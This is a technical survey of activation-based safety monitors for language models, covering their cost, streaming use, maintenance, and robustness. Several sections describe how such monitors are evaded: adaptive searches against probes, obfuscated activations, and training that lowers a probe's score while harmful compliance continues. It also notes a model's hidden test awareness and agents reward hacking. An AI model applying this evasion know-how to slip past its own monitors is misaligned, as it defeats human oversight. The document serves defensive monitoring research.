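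The head has to score a reply while the model writes it, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would push the head to raise its score there too. To avoid this, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by e^z, where z is the averaged score before the sigmoid. If z is −3 at one position in the opening and 2 at one position in the harmful part, the opening position gets 0.7% of their combined weight. The same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

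When the head's score passes a threshold, the production system runs a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 · z_head + 0.45 · z_classifier

Combining them helps because the head's scores correlate less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores do with each other.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
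|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear head, then a combined score | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last step cut the cost eightfold, from 27.8 to 3.5. The first stage of the earlier two-stage system accounted for about 77% of the cost. Replacing that stage with a head that costs almost nothing explains the drop to about 6.4, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10% explains the rest.

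The improvement in false alarms is less clear. The paper compares the 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but its own version of that earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two-stage system without the head had a rate of 0.036%. The last figure in the weaknesses column comes from one discovery in about 198,000 attempts, so it is very uncertain.

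The refusal and escalation rates come from running the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. For every million requests, the head would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500.

### Heads on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and checked only prompts. Their chosen head passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before pooling, whereas Anthropic's head is linear but reads every layer. They did not test an all-layer head, so their results don't show which design is better.

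Reading only one layer makes training on long prompts more practical. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so for a prompt of a million tokens, one layer would take about 8 gigabytes and 46 layers about 377 gigabytes. Even with one layer, Kramár and colleagues could not fit all their long training examples into their chips' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

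Training on long prompts did solve the problem of long inputs for a plain attention head, which then missed only 1.34% of long attacks. The chosen head, which pools over short windows, did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, so changing the pooling rule gave most of the benefit without the extra training.

The table compares the chosen head with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs.

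| Error | Chosen head | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged harmless coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Flagged long harmless prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

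The head costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But it wrongly flags 0.7% of coding prompts, or 7,000 per million, which is a lot if each one leads to a refusal. Its high miss rates on stories and multi-turn attacks are another reason not to rely on it alone.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a system with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that the head scores low, flags those it scores high and sends only the uncertain ones to the larger model, Flash. An attack that scores below the lower threshold still gets through. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The findings informed the misuse detectors that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

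### Checking a reply as the model writes it

A streaming monitor can stop a reply before the user sees its harmful part, but it has to decide without knowing what comes next. The opening of a reply about nerve agents could lead to a history lesson or to instructions. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that, as a result, streaming guards often block sensitive but harmless text and are weaker against jailbreaks.

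*AERIC* (2026) argues for reading the serving model's hidden states because repeated calls to a separate guard are slow and expensive. The amount of computation depends on how the guard is implemented. A guard that checks a 1,000-token reply every 50 tokens processes 10,500 tokens in total if it starts from the beginning each time. If it keeps its earlier computation in memory, it processes only 1,000, but this still requires a second model.

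Many false alarms in streaming monitoring come from individual words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear head on all layers using the average of its highest-scoring windows of text, instead of mostly the single highest. Suppose a harmless biology question has window scores of 6, −2 and −2, and a harmful request has 3, 3 and 2. The harmless question ranks as more dangerous by highest score, but averaging the top two scores gives it 2 and the harmful request 3.

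The method averages eight windows of 16 tokens. Neighbouring windows share 15 tokens, so one extreme token can still raise all eight. He et al. also penalise uneven scores within harmless exchanges, which should reduce such spikes. On tests involving biological weapons, the full method raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 36% relative to strong streaming heads. On more general high-stakes conversations, it improved on the method from *Constitutional Classifiers++* by at most 1.1 points on an AUROC measure that emphasises low false positive rates. The heads also did better on what each layer's attention or MLP added to the hidden state than on the hidden state itself.

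Other streaming systems use layer depth differently. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers according to the text so far, because a fixed layer may miss evidence that appears at another depth. It has 16 million trainable parameters and matches or beats earlier safeguards on several safety benchmarks. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combines features from all layers and applies a classifier trained on complete texts to unfinished ones, without retraining it. The paper suggests a looser threshold early in a model's written reasoning, where the model may only be repeating a sensitive request. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states at a response's first token to predict whether the whole response will be harmful. This leaves the most time to intervene, but the prediction can't reflect anything the model writes afterwards.

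Real-time heads are also useful for agents, which can produce too much text for a second model to read. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes heads that detect when an agent is cheating on its task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, points to an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, those transcripts would give a judge model almost a trillion tokens to read. A head avoids this extra reading only if it runs while the agent works or the operator has stored the hidden states. Otherwise, the backbone has to process each old transcript again before the head can score it.

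### Maintaining a head when the model changes

A head's weights are meaningful only for the backbone it was trained on. Two models with the same design can encode the same property along different directions, so a head moved from one to the other may give meaningless scores. A separate classifier reads text, so it can guard several models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes classifiers based on Claude Haiku 3.5 that guarded both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The paper's linear head read the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments and had to be refitted for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in production.

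A head may still work after a smaller update to the model. He et al. trained heads on the original models and applied them to versions fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers. The heads reached an AUROC of about 0.989 on harmful requests in cipher.

A head's old threshold can stop working after a model update even if its AUROC is still good. Suppose harmless inputs have normally distributed scores and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises every input's score by half a standard deviation, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 3.4% of harmless inputs. An operator needs to retest the head on fresh traffic and reset its threshold after each change to the model. It may also be worth repeating the layer sweep, since fine-tuning can change which layer works best, as it did for Jiao and Anderson.

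Retraining a head doesn't require much data. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples, and Anthropic's researchers found no benefit from using more than about a quarter of their training set. An operator can also update a head to catch a new attack without changing the model's replies. Cunningham and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the classifier separate from the main model's training, since combining the two could introduce side effects and make later fixes harder.

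### Monitors that describe hidden states

Some newer monitors turn hidden states into text instead of a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a hidden state and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's hidden states indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The describing model starts as a copy of the model it examines, so a 100-token description takes about 100 passes through a model of that size. This takes far more compute than a linear head, so the method is better suited to inspecting selected cases closely than to screening every token.

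According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic wants monitors that read hidden states because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

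## Whether depth protects a monitor from optimised inputs

The human attackers in Anthropic's study of low-compute monitors were trying to fool other systems, so the study doesn't show how well those monitors would withstand an attack aimed at them. Such an attack is often an automated search that repeatedly makes small changes to an input and keeps those that bring the attacker closer to a goal. An intermediate layer may still encode the truth about the resulting input, which is one argument for monitoring that layer.

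Suppose a search alters a photograph of a dog until an image classifier labels it a car. The search optimises only the final label, so it can succeed without making the middle layers encode a car. A head halfway through the network may still detect a dog. Similarly, an attacker might optimise a jailbreak until a chatbot complies, while an intermediate layer still encodes that the request is dangerous.

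This protection lasts only while the attacker is not also optimising against the head. An attacker who has a copy of the head, or can train a similar one, can search for an input that both changes the model's output and fools the head.

A simplified calculation suggests how much harder that search could be. For small changes, each head's score falls fastest along one direction in the space of inputs. Suppose k heads have directions at right angles to each other, and fooling any one of them takes a change of size 1. Fooling all of them takes one such step along every direction, for a total size of √k. That is 1.41 for two heads and 2.65 for seven. If each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of c, the size becomes

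√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

which is 1.32 for seven heads with c = 0.5. On this approximation, even heads with completely unrelated weaknesses raise the attacker's cost by only a moderate factor.

The depth of a single head could matter too, but theory alone doesn't settle which depth is safer. The smallest input change that fools a head is about m/g, where m is the distance of its score from the threshold and g is how fast the score changes with the input. An early layer comes before most of the steps that could amplify a small change, so g may be low there. But early heads are usually less accurate, so m may be low as well. A late head with m = 4 and g = 4 takes a change of size 1 to fool. An early head with g = 0.5 would take a change of size 2 if m were 1, but only 0.8 if m were 0.4.

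### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The most thorough tests have been on image classifiers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained linear heads throughout the depth of a ResNet-152 tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice.

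When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output, accuracy fell sharply only at the last few layers, and heads on earlier layers still mostly predicted the original class. In a second test, they attacked individual heads at several depths, and the attacked head's accuracy fell to zero at every depth tested. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late heads largely unaffected, and attacks on middle layers left the early and late heads largely unaffected. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this effect adversarial layer decorrelation.

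To use this effect, they combined the heads with CrossMax, a rule that limits any one head's influence. Suppose three heads score a photograph of a dog, and an attacker has fooled the one on the late layer.

| Head | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 12 |

A plain average gives 1.67 for "dog" and 4 for "car", so the one fooled head decides the result. CrossMax works as follows:

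1. Subtract each head's highest score from all its scores. The rows become (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−12, 0).
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the heads. Both are already 0, so nothing changes here.
3. Take the median for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car". The answer is "dog".

(For heads on one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest score instead of the median, because early heads are less accurate.)

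The full defence also replaced the input with four noisy copies at different resolutions. The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of images the system classified correctly under attack. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies, final output only | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Noisy copies, heads at many depths | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Three such multi-depth models combined | 71.9 | 48.2 |

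The best previous models, which were trained on attacked images, scored 73.7 on CIFAR-10 and 42.7 on CIFAR-100. Reading from many layers seemed to add about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images.

These figures came from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not tune to their defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and designed attacks against the whole ensemble. With the same limit on pixel changes, their attacks reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.9%, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 to 13.6%, compared with 47.9%.

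The original test missed most of these weaknesses because of gradient masking. An attack usually follows the slope of the model's loss towards an input that fools it. CrossMax and the random noise made that slope so jagged that the search often got stuck, even when such an input was close by. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. On CIFAR-10, this step alone cut robust accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. They also built a version of the classifier in which every image was certain to have a nearby input that fooled it. The attack from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so its failures were weak evidence of robustness.

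The first version of the attackers' report put robust accuracy near zero, but its code mistakenly reset the limit on changes in each of up to 20 rounds, so a colour value could change by up to 160 instead of 8. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model with heads at all 54 depths. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, the audience chose from a short list of classes for two attacked images and mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers.

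Even 20% is less than half of the original 48%. Neither adaptive evaluation tested the noisy copies separately from the heads at different depths, so the copies may contribute as much to the remaining robustness as the heads do.

### Later work on layers and ensembles

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that disagreement between depths could also serve as a warning sign. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) applies this idea to images and reports that several attacks disturb a few transitions between layers far more than the rest, while harmless inputs have similar errors throughout. For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the change from each layer to the next and combines the results, so an unusual jump at any depth raises the score. However, an attacker who knows that either detector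 is in use can include smooth transitions in the attack's objective.

Decorrelation also varies between systems. *NEO-KD* (2023) studies image classifiers with several exits, heads that can each give the final answer. It says the exits' predictions are highly correlated because they share many layers, and it uses extra training to make attacks on one exit transfer less to the others. Reading more representations doesn't guarantee robustness, even when they come from separate networks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the robustness of models that combined several vision encoders was limited by the least robust encoder.

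Adversarial images remain an open problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes them to the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. This set has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images that people would put in the class, so an attacker has many directions to search.

### Ordinary jailbreak tests

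For language models, a test result means little unless we know what the attacker was optimising. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds or selects it using the output of the monitor or of another monitor from the same family. An attack is therefore not adaptive if the attacker rewrites a prompt until a chatbot complies but never uses the output of any of these monitors.

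Liu, He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a detector called Sentinel (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026). They trained a two-layer head on the last prompt token at every layer. Among the layers with accurate heads, they chose a few that responded differently to various rewordings of harmful prompts (layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B). Sentinel joins the hidden states from these layers and feeds them to one small network.

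On ordinary jailbreaks, the results fit the argument for intermediate readouts. Presenting a harmful request as role-play or something similar reduced the models' own refusals by 41%, but the performance of mid-layer heads by only 6%. Sentinel was right on 91.2% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 66.5% to 71.8% for three other detectors that use a model's internal signals. The set seems to contain only jailbreaks, so this result doesn't measure false alarms. The training data was also narrow, with 1,000 descriptions of explicit images and 1,000 of harmless home scenes.

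No single layer caught every rewording. In Qwen3-4B, early layers detected requests whose opening framed them as fiction, but the final layers mostly missed them. In other cases, text added at the end mainly disrupted the intermediate layers. An intermediate layer can therefore be the weak point even when nobody has targeted it.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used a signal that needs no trained head. They applied the model's final matrix to hidden states at intermediate layers, which gives provisional next-token probabilities at each token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is.

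They then calculated the fraction of token-to-token steps in which entropy moved in a chosen direction. For example, if entropy goes 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2, it falls in three of four steps, so its score for falling is 0.75. Harmful prompts tended to have more falls in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but more rises in Gemma-7B.

At about 69% depth, this score had an average AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. In Llama, it was between 0.926 and 0.947 at every tested layer from 4 to 26, then fell to 0.865 at the last layer. Because the signal is almost as strong at layer 4 as at layer 22, it may depend more on how a prompt is written than on what it means.

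A test with harder examples supports that reading. Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful requests. The average AUROC fell below chance for all three models, to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. Some of the labels are debatable, since one supposedly harmless prompt asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, but the researchers also conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. They did not optimise any prompts against the detector and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

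### Adaptive tests

Liu and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker full knowledge of the detector Sentinel, including its layers, weights and threshold. An automated search added text to harmful prompts, using the detector's score as feedback. The attack always succeeded against a version that read one layer, taking 13.1 steps on average, but succeeded at most 58% of the time against the multi-layer version, with up to 500 steps. The researchers found that changes which lowered the score at early layers often raised it at deeper ones.

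Reading several layers made this particular search much harder, but the monitor still missed up to 58% of attacks, a weak result that is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim of over 94% accuracy under adversarial attack. The true miss rate may be even higher because, according to the paper, the search tried to lower the scores of all the selected layers at once. Sentinel makes its decision with one network, which an input might fool without fooling every layer. The loss also fluctuated instead of settling, which can happen when a search is too weak to find inputs that exist.

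In a second experiment, the attacker also had to keep the hidden states close to those of a prompt that the model would refuse. This attack failed consistently, but a real attacker would not need to meet that condition.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks directly targeting probes, including those on intermediate layers, can defeat them. Heads may still be a better choice than separate text classifiers. *Activation Monitoring* reports that heads withstood adversarial pressure better at every level of attacker access, but this result does not compare heads at different depths.

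Some multi-layer monitors have a mathematical guarantee. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector for planted instructions that raises an alarm when at least Γ layers vote to raise it. Let R_i be the smallest change in the hidden states that flips layer i's vote. Any change that flips Γ votes must be at least as large as the Γ-th smallest R_i. If five layers have values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 and Γ is 3, no change smaller than 0.8 can turn a unanimous "safe" into an alarm.

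The guarantee covers changes to hidden states, but a small edit to a prompt can change those a great deal. As stated, it protects harmless inputs from false alarms, whereas an attacker trying to avoid detection aims to remove enough votes to fall below Γ.

### Monitors without a fixed target

A fixed detector is vulnerable at any depth. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024) point out in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* that an attacker with a full copy of the detector can test inputs privately and send only those that pass. If the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, it will miss about three in 3,000 attempts, and those three will also work on the real system.

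One defence for image classifiers draws its detectors at random. It averages the activations of a few dozen randomly chosen units in the network's last layers, and keeps the combination as a "fingerprint" if its average differs enough between clean and attacked images. Repeating this produces a large bank of fingerprints. For each new image, the system randomly draws some of them and checks whether their values look more like those of clean or attacked images. An attacker may know the whole bank but can't predict which fingerprints will be drawn.

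Randomness helps only if the detectors in the bank have different weaknesses. If the system draws ten detectors independently and raises an alarm when any one detects the attack, an input that fools 90% of the bank gets through 35% of the time, and an input that fools half gets through 0.1% of the time. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that a standard attack could fool every member of a randomised ensemble when all the members had the same architecture, while more diverse members resisted it better. Fisher and colleagues designed their fingerprints to share few units but drew them only from late layers, so their results don't show whether drawing from several depths would make the weaknesses more varied.

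An attacker can also optimise against the average of many draws, as Zhang and colleagues did with the noise in the *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* defence. If the system makes a new draw for every attempt, an attacker can resend the same input. An input that passes 10% of the time has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven tries, unless the operator blocks the attacker after the first alarm.

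Aremu and colleagues instead use a lasting secret, a key that determines a random direction at each chosen layer of a language model. They fine-tune the model so that its hidden states point along these directions during harmful responses and away from them otherwise. The monitor averages the similarity between the hidden states and these directions over the response. Attackers may know everything except the key, so they can practise only on copies with other keys. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, so a weakness that depends on one key should rarely carry over to another.

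With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless responses, adaptive attacks evaded every unkeyed monitor at least 79% of the time, including an ordinary head that read the same layers as the keyed monitor and had the same training data. The attacks evaded the keyed monitor less than half as often. Because this monitor and the ordinary head read the same layers, the difference between them comes from the secret and the fine-tuning, not from depth.

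The keyed monitor still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful responses produced by four kinds of ordinary jailbreak. A key can't help if the model doesn't produce the secret signal, which could happen with any key when the model represents a harmful response as harmless. The protection also depends on attackers never learning the monitor's decisions, so it may not hold for a system that visibly blocks replies. The method changes the model's weights, which raises separate questions about how training alters the layers that a head reads.

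### An experiment to isolate depth

None of these studies shows whether a head on a middle layer is harder to fool than an equally good one on the last layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan came closest by attacking heads at several depths, but the accuracy of every attacked head fell to 0%, which hid any difference in how hard they were to fool.

A better experiment would put the same kind of head on every layer of one frozen model, with the same training data and pooling rule. Each head would have its own threshold, set to flag 1% of the same harmless inputs. The researcher would then attack each head directly, with equal limits on the change to the input, the number of search steps and the number of restarts. An attack would count as a success only if the head missed it and the model still produced the harmful output. Without the second condition, an attack could succeed by turning a dangerous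 request into a harmless one.

The researcher would repeat the attacks with budgets from very small to large and plot success rate against budget for each layer. If depth protects a head, attacks on the middle layers should need larger budgets to reach the same success rate. If the curves coincide, depth helps only against attackers who don't target the head. Telling a 45% success rate from a 55% one takes about 390 prompts per layer at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, so a test with 100 prompts per layer would miss most differences of that size.

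The experiment would also test every successful input on the heads at all other layers, to measure how many of them it fools. It would compare seven heads on seven different layers with seven separately trained heads on one layer, to find out whether combining depths helps. The attacker has to fool seven heads in both cases, so if the first set were harder to fool, that would be evidence that using different depths helps.

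A failed search for an attack would need checking before it counted as evidence of robustness. Two possible checks are increasing the budget until the attack succeeds and trying attacks that don't use the gradient of the loss. Zhang and colleagues' experience also suggests saving the final inputs and having a separate program verify both the limits and the results.

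## How a head's training signal changes the layers it reads

A developer who trains a model on a head's score changes the model's weights, whereas an attacker who optimises against the head changes the model's inputs. The changed weights may include those of the layers the head reads. How those layers change depends on the path from the score back to the weights, and on whether training fits the score to labels or pushes it up or down.

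### How a score reaches the weights

Neural networks learn by following gradients. The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a head reads the hidden state h at layer ℓ and outputs a score s, and the loss L depends on s. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ_k, the weights of layer k, is

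∂L/∂θ_k = (∂L/∂s) · (∂s/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ_k)

The last factor is the effect of layer k's weights on the hidden state. A stop-gradient sets this factor to zero for every layer, so training the head updates only its weights and leaves the model's hidden states and outputs unchanged. The *IG-RFT* robot critic from Su and colleagues uses a stop-gradient.

Without a stop-gradient, the gradient of the head's loss is generally nonzero for the weights of layers 1 to ℓ, where ℓ is the layer the head reads. It is zero for the layers above ℓ because the model computes the head's input before those layers run. A loss on layer 20 of a 32-layer model therefore changes the weights of layers 1 to 20 but not those of layers 21 to 32. The upper layers may still produce different outputs because they receive different hidden states.

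Developers use this gradient for two purposes. One is to fine-tune a reward model, where the loss measures how badly the score fits human comparisons, and the layers change so that the head can read those preferences more easily. The other is to train a generator to get a high score from a fixed head. The generator's layers then change in whatever way raises the score, whether or not the output improves.

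For text there is an obstacle. A model samples discrete tokens, and a tiny change in the weights can't turn one token into a slightly different one, so a gradient can't pass back through the sampling step. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by sampling answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), and the answer gets the score R(y), the average score is

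E[R(y)] = Σ p(y) R(y)

The model's weights affect p. They also affect R if the score comes from a head on the model's own hidden states. The product rule then gives two sums:

∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇R(y)

Because ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p(y) with p(y) ∇log p(y), and both sums become averages over sampled answers:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version for any mixture of random and deterministic steps. The term with ∇log p changes how likely each answer is. It reaches every layer, because every layer contributes to p(y), but it uses the score only as a number that weights the answer. The term with ∇R changes the score the same answer receives. For a head on layer ℓ, this term is the direct gradient described above, and it reaches layers 1 to ℓ.

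Implementations usually treat the score as a constant and so drop E[∇R(y)]. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) note in *DiCE* that people often ignore this term because the reward often doesn't depend on the weights. Dropping it is exactly right if the head reads a frozen copy of the model, which processes the finished text separately. Freezing only the head isn't enough, because the hidden states it reads still come from the model being trained.

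Omitting the ∇R term can reverse the direction of learning. In a toy example from Foerster and colleagues, a model gives answer A with probability θ and answer B otherwise. A scores 1 − θ and B scores 1 + θ, so the average score is 1 + θ − 2θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. At θ = 0.1, the ∇log p term is −0.2 and the ∇R term is 0.8. Training with both terms raises θ towards 0.25, while training without the ∇R term lowers it towards 0.

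For a safety head, though, dropping the E[∇R(y)] term is probably an advantage. An update along this term raises the scores of answers the model already gives, and it can do so by changing the model's hidden states while the answers stay the same. The remaining term has no such direct effect, but it still changes weights throughout the model, so the hidden states can drift and an old head can become wrong.

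### Lowering a score without removing information

Suppose a layer's hidden state is (1, 1) while a model writes a harmful answer and (−1, −1) while it writes a harmless one. A probe reads the first coordinate and flags anything above zero. To make the model safer, a developer adds a penalty on the probe's score during harmful answers and lets the gradient flow into the layer. The penalty moves harmful states from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), leaving the second coordinate unchanged because the score doesn't depend on it.

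The old probe now scores every state −1, so it flags nothing and its AUROC has dropped from 1 to 0.5. But a new probe that reads the second coordinate still separates the two classes perfectly. Later layers also receive that coordinate, so they can still produce the harmful answer.

| | State during harmful answers | Old probe | Best fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | Flags all of them | Separates the classes |
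| Score lowered | (−1, 1) | Flags none | Separates the classes |
| Information removed | (−1, −1) | Flags none | Can't separate them |

The old probe can't distinguish the last two rows. Telling them apart requires a new probe, trained on the new model's hidden states, and a test of whether the model's answers have changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a real example of the middle row, in which a language model's hidden states crossed a fixed probe's boundary while the model kept complying with harmful requests.

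A probe refitted after the first move would read the second coordinate, and the same penalty would then push harmful states on to (−1, −1). The penalty would have pushed them there directly if the probe had weighted both coordinates equally from the start. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates and may encode a property along many directions, so one or two rounds of refitting are unlikely to be enough. If the head reads only one token, later layers may also get the same information from other tokens through attention.

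### Earlier work on losses inside the stack

Researchers were putting losses on inner layers before transformers existed. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) gave each hidden layer of an image classifier its own small classifier and added those classifiers' losses to the main one. They wanted early layers to learn useful features directly, instead of relying only on weak gradients from the far end of the network. The method gave the best results at the time on four image benchmarks, and training converged faster.

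Lee and colleagues worried that this could damage the final output but found no sign of it. Their design limited the risk by switching off each inner loss once it fell below a threshold.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, and the drop was larger when the intermediate classifier was closer to the input. They attributed this to the early layers learning features for the nearby classifier and discarding information that later layers needed.

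The harm was much smaller in a DenseNet, where every layer receives the separate outputs of all earlier layers, so later layers can bypass features that training has shaped to suit the intermediate classifier. Standard transformers add each layer's output to a running total, as ResNets do, so the warning may well apply to them.

Kojima (2024), in *Intermediate direct preference optimization*, tried inner losses on a language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the probabilities from a frozen copy. Kojima also computed this loss from the next-token scores that intermediate layers would give, and trained a 32-layer Mistral model on

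0.9 × (final-layer loss) + 0.1 × (average intermediate loss)

GPT-4 then compared the new model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Layers with an extra loss | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 20 |
| 16 | 50 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 22 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 11 and 22 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 16 and 22 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 30 and 31 | 65 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

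Kojima concludes that a loss nearer the output works better, and among single layers, the deepest won most often. But the test had only 40 prompts, and layer 22 beat layer 11 by just three. The version with losses at layers 11 and 22 won 21 of 40 comparisons (52.5%) against a model trained with ordinary DPO.

In a second, more direct measurement of what the extra loss does to a layer, Kojima read the preference for the better answer from every layer of the model trained with a loss at layer 22. The preference peaked at layer 22. Applying a loss at an inner layer therefore makes a property easier to read at that layer, at least in the form that the loss uses.

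### A video generator trained on its own block 8

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured what happens when a generator learns to please a head on its own layers. The generator, Wan2.1, has 1.3 billion parameters and turns noise into a video over many denoising steps. It works on latents, which are compressed versions of videos. The head pools the hidden states of block 8 with attention and passes the result to a small multilayer network. It first learned from pairs of videos with the Bradley-Terry loss, after which the researchers froze it and trained the generator to raise its score. Each update works like this:

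1. The generator starts from noise and runs most of its denoising steps without recording gradients.
2. It takes one more step with gradients, which produces a partly denoised latent.
3. The same generator processes this latent up to block 8, and the head scores the result.
4. The gradient flows back from the score through blocks 8 to 1, into the latent, and through the denoising step that produced it.

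The blocks after the eighth receive no gradient from the scoring pass, but they receive one from the denoising step, which uses the whole generator. Training can therefore raise the score by changing the videos or by changing how the first eight blocks encode them.

With no other constraint, the score approached 0.95 within about 20 updates, but the videos were blurry by update 15, showed grid-like artefacts by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. Adding the generator's original training loss on real videos slowed the damage. Su and colleagues followed one such run across three checkpoints.

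| | Start | Update 500 | Update 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Average score of real latents | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Average score of generated latents | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Spread of generated features | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

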